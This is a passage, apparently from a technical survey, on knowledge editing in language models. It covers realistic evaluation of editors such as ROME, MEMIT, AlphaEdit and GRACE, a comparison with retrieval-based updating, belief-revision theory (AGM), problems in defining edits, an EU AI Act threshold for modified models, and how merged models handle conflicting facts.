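Earlier tests gave the model part of the answer. They usually checked one token at a time and supplied the correct preceding tokens, a method called teacher forcing. Suppose an edit says that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola, but the edited model would answer "Juan Coppola". After the model gets "Horacio" wrong, the test program inserts the correct name and has the model predict the next token. The model then produces "Coppola" and scores 50% (treating each name as one token). Teacher forcing is useful in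 training, but in real use nobody supplies the correct first name, and one mistake can lead to others.

The usual test also cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one, so it misses anything the model would have added. To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues edited Llama 3 (8B) on 3,000 QAEdit questions and varied the test. Each row of the table makes one more part of the test realistic.

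| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| With instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Another model marks the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

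Removing the correct preceding tokens lowered ROME's score by about 8 points and WISE's by about 25. Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered the score of every editor except GRACE by over 17 points. For example, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model began with the target answer, "April 1st", but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

Some of these failures reveal little about the knowledge stored in the model. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. It had the new fact but did not stop after giving it, which is a serious fault in a product but a different one from giving the wrong name.

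Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits in a row. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5% efficacy across three models, and the other editors averaged 9.3%. ROME scored 0.1%, even in a corrected version that computes the subject's key consistently. Fine-tuning did poorly on unrelated questions, with a locality of 0.4% in Llama 3. GRACE had perfect locality but an efficacy of about 2%.

A smaller test used five batches of 20 MEMIT edits, with the earlier batches rechecked after each new one. Later edits disrupted earlier ones, and new edits became less effective.

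### Weight editing compared with retrieval

Ren and colleagues compared weight edits, which often fail, with looking up the new facts. They used SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), which stores new facts as text. When a question arrives, SCR retrieves the closest facts, filters them and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Each model generated its answers freely, and another model marked them. The marking agreed with human judgement on 96% of a sample of 250 answers.

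The table gives results for Llama 3.1 (8B) after a series of edits covering the whole zsRE set.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| WISE | 2.8% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
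| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

Locality is scored against the benchmark's answers, which the unedited model often doesn't know, so that model scored only 14.3%. AlphaEdit's 8.4% is therefore a loss of about two-fifths of the original score, not a change to 92% of the answers. On a second set of false facts, AlphaEdit's locality fell much further, from 30.2% to 1.3%, while SCR's was 28.4%.

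SCR had a higher average over the four measures than every weight editor, on all the models and both sets of facts. But in Qwen3 (14B), separate ROME edits had an efficacy of 68%, compared with 49% for SCR. SCR can also disturb unrelated answers. In Llama 2 (7B), its locality on the second set of facts was 11.6%, down from 29.7% without any edits.

Retrieval helped most with portability. SCR scored 46.4%, more than five times AlphaEdit's 8.6%. Using both together gave 26.8%, so here the weight edits made it harder for the model to reason from facts in its prompt. SCR also answered 53% of the questions about a set of new, news-like events, while AlphaEdit answered 14%.

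The advantage of weight editing is that the model answers faster once the edits are in place. AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit, and the edited model then took 0.83 seconds to answer a question. Adding a fact to SCR took practically no time, but with 1,000 stored facts each answer took 1.75 seconds. At these rates, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits take nearly four hours and save 0.92 seconds per question, so AlphaEdit takes less time overall after about 15,000 questions. That is very few for a widely used model, but faster answers are of little use if they are worse.

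### An explanation from weak directions

Ren and colleagues argue that damage from weight editing has a geometric cause. Suppose we record a layer's activations for n texts, subtract their average and put them in the columns of a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into directions, each with a singular value σ. The typical size of the activations along direction k is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts an activation by c in that direction, the relative change is

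Rₖ = √n · |c| / σₖ

The same shift is therefore much larger relative to the normal signal in a weak direction. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1, the largest singular value was about 4,900 and the smallest about 0.00004, measured on 100,000 texts. A shift of 0.01 is less than 0.1% of the normal signal in the strongest direction, but about 80,000 times that in the weakest. If every edit pushes the same way, the distortion also grows in proportion to the number of edits.

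The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Some directions in the activations are extremely weak.
- A single edit is small enough for its effect to be approximately linear.
- The directions themselves stay put while the edits accumulate.

Ren and colleagues find good support for the first and, in most layers, for the second. They find that the third fails in long series of edits because the weak directions drift quickly. They expect this to make matters worse, as in the representation shattering described in the previous section.

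Even if all three assumptions held, a large relative change might do no harm, because the model may not use a direction in which it has almost no signal. Ren and colleagues state that they do not assume weak directions carry meaning. As evidence of harm, they show that efficacy fell as the typical Rₖ rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. However, both quantities change with the number of edits, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. For AlphaEdit the correlation was only −0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance.

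Single edits with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all changed the activations in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 by the same average (1.79) and the same maximum (3.92). Identical effects are unlikely from different editors, some of which change one layer and some several. Part of the measured change may therefore come from something other than the edits, so this explanation of the collapse is not well established, though the collapse itself is.

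### Models that reason before they answer

Ren and colleagues also edited a reasoning model, the 8-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, which writes out its reasoning before answering. After a series of zsRE edits, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 46% in this model, compared with 69.5% in the ordinary Llama 3.1. SCR reached 90%.

An edited model can start with the new answer and then abandon it while reasoning. One edit changed the constellation of the star Tau Herculis to "Hornax". The model first output "Hornax", then treated it as the star's name and gave the constellation as Hercules, the original and correct answer. Another edit made Darius III the spouse of the Greek king Atreus. The model first output Darius, then generated doubts about whether a Greek king belonged in the Persian Empire, and finally rejected the claim.

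The reasoning did not always lead back to the old fact. After an edit that made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, the model's reasoning ended with the Frankish king Clovis I, who is neither the old answer nor the new one. These are selected cases, so they do not show how often each kind of failure happens. But they suggest why changing the next token is not enough for such a model. Its reasoning draws on many related facts, and the edit left most of them unchanged.

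The edits also affected general reasoning. The unedited model averaged 53.5% on five sets of mathematics problems. After 10 ROME edits it scored 50.7%, and after 100 it scored zero. After 100 AlphaEdit edits it still scored 53.1%, so AlphaEdit can evidently preserve mathematical ability while doing badly on locality and portability. Ren and colleagues suggest that it may suit general fine-tuning better than editing particular facts.

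### Disagreement about how to measure locality

The low locality of unedited models is part of a wider problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to Llama 3 (8B) before making any edits. Only 33% of its answers agreed with the benchmark's, so most of the questions tested for damage to knowledge that the model never had.

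Teacher forcing also distorts these scores. Llama 3 got 37.6% of the tokens right on questions it could not answer, compared with 40.6% on questions it could. Once a test supplies "Massachusetts", a model will probably continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with itself. For an unrelated question, let p be the original model's probabilities for the next token and q the edited model's. One measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

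D = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

summed over all tokens t. It is zero if nothing has changed. A simpler measure is the share of the k most likely tokens that stay on the list after the edit.

One experiment tested which scores respond to real changes by varying the weight that MEMIT gives to old knowledge by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact, the two usual locality scores moved by less than three points, but the share of questions whose most likely token stayed the same after editing rose steadily from 74% to 95% as the weight increased.

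They then made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in a single batch with ten editors. The table gives four of them.

| Editor | Efficacy | Usual locality score | Most likely next token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.6% | 89.3% | 100% |
| WISE | 18.0% | 83.4% | 97.7% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 87.2% | 71.2% |
| PMET | 99.2% | 83.9% | 61.2% |

WISE and PMET did about equal damage by the usual score. On the new score, PMET changed the most likely token for nearly two-fifths of the questions, while WISE changed almost nothing but also inserted few of the facts. AlphaEdit, despite its mathematical protection, disturbed the model more than MEMIT did. This doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues' results, because they made their edits in a series of batches, which gives MEMIT more chance to collapse.

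Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the new measure can count a harmless change of wording as damage, because it uses only the first token after the question. This probably happened on zsRE, where the usual locality scores often rose after editing. The edits may have taught the model to give short answers like those in the benchmark, which would change the first token without changing any knowledge.

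The choice of measure also affects the comparison with retrieval. In a supplementary test, Ren and colleagues counted how often a model's answers to unrelated questions stayed exactly the same after a series of edits. GRACE and WISE, which store edits in a separate memory, left 100% and 67% of the answers unchanged. SCR left 46% unchanged and AlphaEdit 1.3%, so SCR is far ahead of AlphaEdit by either measure but behind GRACE and WISE on this one.

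### The case for continuing to edit weights

None of these critics argues for giving up on weight editing. Yang and colleagues think it is worth pursuing, and they did not test methods that put the new facts in the prompt. Ren and colleagues call their theory a hypothesis that evidence could refute. They say weight editing may still work under carefully controlled conditions or with better constraints on the changes, and they treat SCR more as a reference point than a competitor.

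Some of the failures may also come from poor settings. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, AlphaEdit scored zero after a series of edits to the chat version of Llama 2 (7B). In Li and colleagues' paper on the editor ALOE, AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama 2 (7B) was between 82% and 98% after 839 to 1,301 edits. The two groups used different tests and settings, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. But settings can make a large difference. Ren and colleagues raised AlphaEdit's efficacy after a series of zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 from 37% to 67% by increasing the penalty on the size of its changes tenfold.

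ALOE itself is a recent attempt at a repair. AlphaEdit adds a fixed change to the matrix, which acts on every input that has some component in the changed directions. ALOE instead computes

output = Wh + g₁(h)u₁ + g₂(h)u₂ + …

where h is the layer's input, uᵢ carries the new fact for edit i, and gᵢ is a gate. The gate is exactly zero when the input does not match the edit, so the layer then behaves as it did before. On three models and three sets of facts, efficacy stayed above 95% after as many as 1,301 edits.

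The tradeoff is the poor coverage of rewordings mentioned earlier. In a Llama 3.1 model with 839 edits, the gates opened to an average of 0.86 for the original requests but only 0.06 for rewordings. Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and found that the step that sets the gates' thresholds provides most of the locality but slightly reduces generalization. ALOE also adds two vectors for every edit, so storage and computation grow with the number of facts, as they do for an external memory.

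## From 2024: what should count as a change in a model's knowledge

The tests in the previous section give conflicting results about which editors work, partly because researchers have never agreed on what a successful edit should change. They could look for the change in three places.

### Three levels of change

The first standard for a change in a model's knowledge is that its weights change. The second is that the model computes different activations for a text about the fact, and the third is that it gives different answers. The table shows three cases in which these standards lead to different conclusions.

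| What happens | Weights | Activations | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer reorders the units of an MLP layer | Almost all of that layer's weights change | Same numbers in a new order inside the layer; residual stream unchanged | No change |
| A prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Rome | No change | Change | Change |
| A ROME edit places the tower in Rome | One matrix changes | Change | Change, but the old answer is often recoverable |

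The weight standard would count the reordered layer as new knowledge, although no user could notice a difference. The answer standard would count the ROME edit as complete, although the mask that Holmov and colleagues trained on other edits brings back most of the old answers. The answer standard also depends on which questions a tester asks. For example, the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one biography per person could recite a person's employer but not name it when asked. The activation standard avoids some of these problems, but someone has to decide which of a model's many activations represent the fact.

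### The theory of belief revision

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1980s: how should a rational person's beliefs change when they learn something new? The dominant theory is AGM, which takes its name from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which already includes everything that follows logically from it. Three operations can change the set:

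- **Expansion**, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences, and removes nothing.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, removes enough sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- **Revision**, K * p, adds p and removes whatever is needed to keep the set consistent.

The guiding principle is minimal change, which means that people should give up beliefs only when they have to, and then as few as possible. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

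K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

where ¬p means "not p". To accept p, a person first gives up the belief that p is false and then adds p.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives an example that can be worked through this way. Someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that John and Pedro are compatriots. If "compatriots" means people born in the same country, these beliefs imply that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The person then learns p, that Massaguassú is in Brazil. The three old beliefs together imply ¬p, so the contraction has to remove at least one of them, and one is enough. The expansion then adds p and whatever follows.

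| Belief given up | What follows after adding p |
|---|---|
| John was born in Portugal | Both men were born in Brazil |
| Pedro was born in Massaguassú | Both men were born in Portugal |
| John and Pedro are compatriots | John was born in Portugal and Pedro in Brazil |

AGM permits all three results. Choosing among them requires a ranking of beliefs by how much each is worth keeping, which Gärdenfors called epistemic entrenchment. A law of nature, for example, usually ranks above a single observation. If the first two options in the table tie, the standard method keeps only the beliefs common to both. The person then still believes that the men are compatriots but has no view on where either was born.

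Even the principle that belief change should be minimal is disputed. One AGM rule, called Recovery, requires that removing a belief and putting it back restores everything that was lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and believes it. The reader then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel.

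Two people can also have the same beliefs and rightly revise them differently. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Two language models could likewise give the same answers before an edit and rightly give different answers after it. A benchmark that uses one list of correct answers for every model doesn't allow for this.

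### What the theory assumes and language models lack

AGM assumes a perfectly logical believer. Language models fall far short of this even before any edit, as GPT-J's results on MQuAKE showed. Humans fall short too, so Levi described K as the sentences a person is committed to believing, whether or not they do believe them. On that reading, AGM is a standard for judging a model's revisions, so a model's failure to meet it doesn't count against the theory.

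Other assumptions are harder to carry over. AGM starts from a known set of sentences, while researchers have to infer a model's beliefs from its answers, which vary with the wording of the prompt. In AGM a person either believes a sentence or doesn't, while a language model assigns a probability to every continuation. Camargo (2026) points out in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that AGM does not focus on degrees of conviction and leaves out beliefs about one's own beliefs. Almeida and Casals also note that exact revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

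AGM's revision rules also include Success, which requires the person to accept every new sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most controversial of the basic rules. In some alternatives, the person first decides whether the new sentence is credible and leaves K unchanged if it isn't. Editing researchers nearly always assume Success, since they score an edit by whether the model accepts it.

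ROME and similar editors have no separate contraction step. In AGM's terms, their edits are closer to adding p without fully giving up ¬p.

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) shows that AGM can describe at least some neural networks. These networks have only zeros and ones as inputs and outputs, so a logical formula can state everything such a network computes. Training moves the network from one formula to the next, and Aravanis models these steps with AGM-style revision and contraction. This approach defines a network's knowledge by its outputs, which works for a network with ten inputs and therefore 1,024 possible input patterns. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and a formula covering them all would still not show which prompts express the same claim.

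### Twelve problems with editing

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing is a form of belief revision and has inherited its unsolved problems. They list twelve problems in three groups.

| Group | Problem | A question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | Background beliefs | What did the model believe before the edit that affects what it should conclude? |
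| | Many possible worlds | If Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, which country are they from? |
| | Complete corrigibility | What else is true if the Moon is made of cheese? |
| | Missing context | Who says that the Space Needle is in London, and on what evidence? |
| | Coherence at all cost | How much computation is consistency worth? |
| Building benchmarks | Labelling consequences | How likely is a newly discovered vertebrate to be venomous? |
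| | Vague claims | When does somebody live "paycheck to paycheck"? |
| | Correcting errors | Can editors fix a model's real mistakes? |
| Assuming editable beliefs | Agent or simulator | Does the model have beliefs of its own or imitate those of many writers? |
| | Agent or database | Who is responsible for contradictions, the model or its developers? |
| | No learned way to update | Why would a few training steps on one sentence produce a rational revision? |
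| | Degrees of confidence | Does a model express doubt in its probabilities or in its words? |

Researchers have made progress on some of these problems since 2024. QAEdit, for example, tests whether editing methods can correct a model's real mistakes. Other problems are as hard for people as for models. Hase and colleagues point out that experts may reasonably disagree about the venomous vertebrate, and that averaging their estimates would hide a split into two camps.

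### Which country are Obama and Trudeau from?

Suppose a reliable source says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The usual test would check the probability that the edited model gives to "American" after "Obama's nationality is", but nobody can say what that probability should be. The philosopher David Lewis's proposal to choose the possible world most similar to our own doesn't help much here, because changing Obama's nationality seems about as large a departure as changing Trudeau's.

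A calculation shows how much depends on what the model believed before. Suppose that it was 99.9% sure that Obama is American and gave the remaining 0.1% to Canadian. Suppose also that it was 99% sure that Trudeau is Canadian and gave the remaining 1% to American. If the two beliefs are independent, the chances of the two ways to be compatriots are

both American: 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999

both Canadian: 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099

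Given that one of them is true, the model should assign a 91% probability to both men being American. If it had assigned 99% to each man's nationality, that probability would be 50%. Both versions of the model would have passed any test of knowledge of the two nationalities.

Hase and colleagues illustrate the same dependence with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If every raven seen so far was black and only one object in the world remains unseen, finding that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions remain, the apple is almost no evidence. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple if they have different beliefs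 about the number of unseen objects. To judge an edited model fairly, a tester would first have to measure its relevant background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had done so.

The problem is common even for simple edits. If a model learns only that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, many new addresses are possible, and there is little reason to prefer one.

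### Missing context and many speakers

A typical edit consists of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in", and an answer, such as "London". A person who heard this would want to know who said it, how they knew, and whether they were joking, but the editing algorithm gets none of that information. Hase and colleagues add that developers have conflicting aims, because they want a model to accept any edit they make themselves but want a public chatbot to doubt false claims from its users. The same sentence should therefore have different effects depending on its source, which the edit does not include.

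It is also unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Language models learn from text by millions of people who disagree. On one view, which Hase and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by Jacob Andreas, a model simulates these writers, and beliefs belong only to the writer it is simulating. An edit might then change what the model writes in the style of an encyclopaedia but not in the style of a travel blog. But developers train chatbots further to give truthful and consistent answers, which may give them something closer to a single set of beliefs. Hase and colleagues say nobody knows how far this has gone.

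This makes failed edits hard to diagnose. If an edited model gives the old answer in a new setting, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be correctly imitating a writer who doesn't know the new fact. These causes have different remedies, and the tests described so far don't distinguish between them.

Confidence raises a similar difficulty, because a model can express it in two ways. A model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* can give that answer a probability of 80%, or it can give a probability of 100% to "*Cowboy Carter*, I am 80% sure of it". Raising the title's probability to 95% in the first case has no predictable effect on what the model writes about its own confidence. Editing methods change the probabilities, but further training may have taught chatbots to express doubt in words.

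### A test against exact answers

Hase and colleagues got around the lack of agreed answers by building a small world in which they could calculate the answers. They took names and facts from Wikidata and paired ten relations, so that one fact about a person or thing made another more likely. For example, a person's school affected their probable occupation, and a player's position affected their probable team. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture", covering 100,000 facts. They deliberately made the sentences noisy. Of the ten sentences about each fact, at least six gave the true answer. The text also contained sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences in which a statement was labeled true or false.

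The researchers trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this text, and it learned more than 90% of the facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. For each subject and relation, the Bayesian model counts how often each answer appears and computes

P(answer) = (1 + number of sentences with that answer) / (number of possible answers + number of sentences)

An edit counts as a batch of extra sentences, either 1,000 or just enough to raise the new answer to 95%. To predict an occupation, the Bayesian model averages over the schools a person may have attended:

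P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school)

If a person has only two possible schools, with eight sentences for a film school and two for an architecture school, the probability of the architecture school is (1 + 2) / (2 + 10), or 25%. After an edit worth 1,000 sentences for the architecture school, it is 1,003 / 1,012, or 99%. If 70% of people from the architecture school and 10% of those from the film school become architects, the edit should also change the probability that this person is an architect by an exact amount, from 25% to 69%.

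The researchers then edited the transformer with LoRA, using rank-1 changes to its MLP layers, and compared it with the Bayesian model on 5,000 test cases. The table shows how often the transformer's answer matched the Bayesian model's most probable one. The two columns on the right cover only edits that should also have changed a second answer about the same subject.

| Question about | All edits: before | After | Second answer should change: before | After |
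|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Another fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Another relation for another subject | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

The edits always worked on the fact itself and hardly affected other subjects, so they would score well on efficacy and locality. But when a second answer should have changed, it almost never changed to the right one. One edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university. By the rules of this world, her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but in the edited model it did not.

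The probabilities show the same pattern. The average gap between the transformer's probability and the Bayesian one fell from 0.23 to 0.05 for the edited fact, but rose from 0.34 to 0.59 for second answers that should have changed. The edited model also gave a high probability to the sentence about Coates's new university, but not to the same sentence followed by "is true". Across all edits, the error on such true-or-false sentences rose from 0.40 to 0.52. Errors on "and", "or" and "not" were already substantial before editing and barely changed. This small model had apparently memorized sentences containing these words without learning what the words mean.

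The 1% figure depends on a debatable choice of standard. The Bayesian model against which the edited transformer is compared predicts a person's occupation only from their probable school. It uses the sentences that call Coates a Hollywood producer to estimate what people from her school do, but not as direct evidence about her. Someone who had read those sentences could reasonably still believe she was a producer after learning that she went to a different university. The transformer may also have stored her school and occupation as separate facts, as Abe did with his two beliefs, in which case its answer would be sensible. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible and that a larger transformer might do better.

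### Whether to edit at all

According to Hase and colleagues, Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad had already argued in 2023 that people should not treat language models as editable stores of knowledge, because the models are neither knowledgeable enough nor editable enough. They recommended work on three alternatives: updating a collection of documents that the model consults, continuing to train the model on new data, and editing broader concepts instead of single facts.

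Ren and colleagues' results with retrieval support the first alternative, at least for current methods. But Pinter and Elhadad recognized that retrieved documents may conflict with what the weights hold, as happened in 2020 when Zhu and colleagues changed only FaE's table of facts. Pinter and Elhadad also described continued training as much like editing, so it faces the same question of what should follow from a new fact. Hase and colleagues accept many of the practical criticisms but think editing is necessary, because models in use have to learn new facts and developers should be able to control individual beliefs.

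### When an internal state counts as a belief

An edit can only change a belief if the model has something that deserves the name. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for it in the activations, partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's activations and predicts whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions that what the probe finds should meet:

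- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it gives matching results for rewordings, and opposite results for a sentence and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

No single condition is enough. An earlier probe had high accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probe had found something other than truth. Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, since a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent as one of "this is true". To check whether the model uses a representation, researchers can alter its activations.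 If they shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper for the rain, it was probably using that representation.

A model can meet each of the four conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein chose them partly because they are useful to researchers. Uniformity, for example, matters mainly because nobody could work with a representation that differed for every sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that there may be no language model that meets the conditions, and they think that talking about models' beliefs would then not be very helpful.

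Under these conditions, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome must do much more than change the model's answer. The probe should classify "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true in several wordings and its negation as false, and the model should use the claim when it plans a trip. Belief depth, described in a later section, involves similar criteria for claims implanted by training. However, Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to say how beliefs should change when a model's weights change. Researchers can use their conditions to judge whether a model has a belief before and after an edit, but not whether the change was rational.

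### Success for a stated purpose

Many of the twelve problems become easier if the person making an edit says what it is for. The forum post *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* does this for an imaginary chatbot that should not help users find poisonous mushrooms. Its developers replace every fact about where such mushrooms grow with a random one. Each edit could pass the usual tests and the plan could still fail, because the list of facts may be incomplete, a user may paste the missing information into the prompt, or the chatbot may persuade people that foraging is safe.

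The purpose also helps decide which of the three levels matters. When a country gets a new prime minister, the model should give the new name and its main consequences but keep the old fact, because people will still ask who held the office before. For hazardous knowledge, the removal fails if somebody can recover the old fact, so testers have to look beyond the model's ordinary answers. For the claim about Obama and Trudeau, the person making the edit can state which country they mean.

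Even when an edit has a stated purpose, the developers have to decide which side effects to look for, and the edit may serve its purpose but do damage that nobody thought to test for.

### A legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act raises a related question about whole models. It imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model needs to know whether it has become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the answer depends on computation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

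The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 27* that the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly, and that the Commission assumes it has above the threshold. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Another firm, Orrick, notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the threshold applies only to outside companies. The model legally remains the same however much further the original provider trains it.

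Knowledge edits use far less computation than the threshold. AlphaEdit takes 14 seconds per edit, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second it would take more than two million edits to reach even a third of 10²³ operations. Merging by plain averaging needs almost no computation.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, also published by the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) instead propose comparing what the original and modified models can do, or their answers to individual questions. They treat computation as one possible proxy, to use only if experiments show that it predicts changes in behaviour. They compare a model whose parts have all changed while its behaviour stayed the same to the Ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. A behavioural test would count this as the same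 model. Such a test would still need a cut-off for how much change makes a model new, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say that no objective one exists. They also note that fine-tuning a model to be highly proficient in chemical or biological knowledge, or to forget such knowledge, could alter its risks. A company could do either with far less than a third of the original computation.

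## From 2024: whether merged models keep the facts of each parent

Averaging two models can change thousands of facts at once. Most studies of merging would not detect this, because they measure skills such as coding or summarizing. A skill score averages over many questions, so a merged model can keep 95% of a parent's score and still lose any particular fact that the parent learned. The parents may also contradict each other on facts, which is mostly not a problem with skills.

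The arithmetic of merging has no rule for such cases. Treat one weight matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key, and suppose that the original model returns v₀ for some subject. Parent A has learned a new value, v_A. Parent B has learned nothing about the subject and still returns v₀. Averaging the two matrices gives

½v_A + ½v₀

so the new answer competes with the old one on equal terms. With ten parents, only a tenth of the change survives. Adding task vectors restores its full strength, as long as the other parents' changes don't respond to the same key. If B has instead learned v_B for the subject, the average is ½v_A + ½v_B, and adding the task vectors gives v_A + v_B − v₀. The merged model's answer then depends on details such as the lengths of the vectors, and not on which parent had better evidence.

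### What a fair merge would require

Logicians call the problem of combining inconsistent sources belief merging. AGM revision gives priority to the new sentence, whereas in belief merging no source comes first. In *Merging Information Under Constraints* (2002), Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez set out conditions that a merge should satisfy. The main ones are:

- The result is consistent, and it respects background rules that everyone accepts, such as that a person has only one birthplace.
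- If the sources contradict neither each other nor the rules, the result contains everything they claim.
- Only the content of the claims matters, not their wording.
- A merge of two sources favours neither. If the result is compatible with one of them, it is compatible with the other.
- If two groups of sources would reach compatible results separately, merging everyone gives those results combined.

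A majority vote on each claim can violate the consistency condition, even though it seems fair. Suppose three sources disagree about where Anna and Ben were born.

| | Anna was born in Norway | Ben was born in Norway | Both were born in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Source 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each source is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. One method that meets the conditions is to find the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes across all the sources. The result depends on which claims are counted. If only the two birthplaces count, "both in Norway" requires two changes, one to source 2 and one to source 3. "Only Anna" and "only Ben" require three changes each, and "neither" requires four. The merged view is therefore that both were born in Norway. If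 the last column also counts as a separate claim, the first three options tie at four changes, and the merged view is only that at least one of the two was born in Norway.

A model's weights contain no list of claims to count, so researchers can't apply such a method to them directly. But they can still use the conditions to test a merged model, which should keep any fact that no parent contradicts. Plain averaging is likely to fail this test because the weights don't distinguish a parent that never learned a fact from one that contradicts it. Both return some value for the key, and the average includes that value.

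### Tests of merged skills

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) reports 384 merges of specialized versions of Google's PaLM-2. The models had between 1 and 64 billion weights. Each specialist had learned one of eight kinds of task, and each merge combined two to eight specialists. A score of 1 means the merged model does as well as each specialist on that specialist's task.

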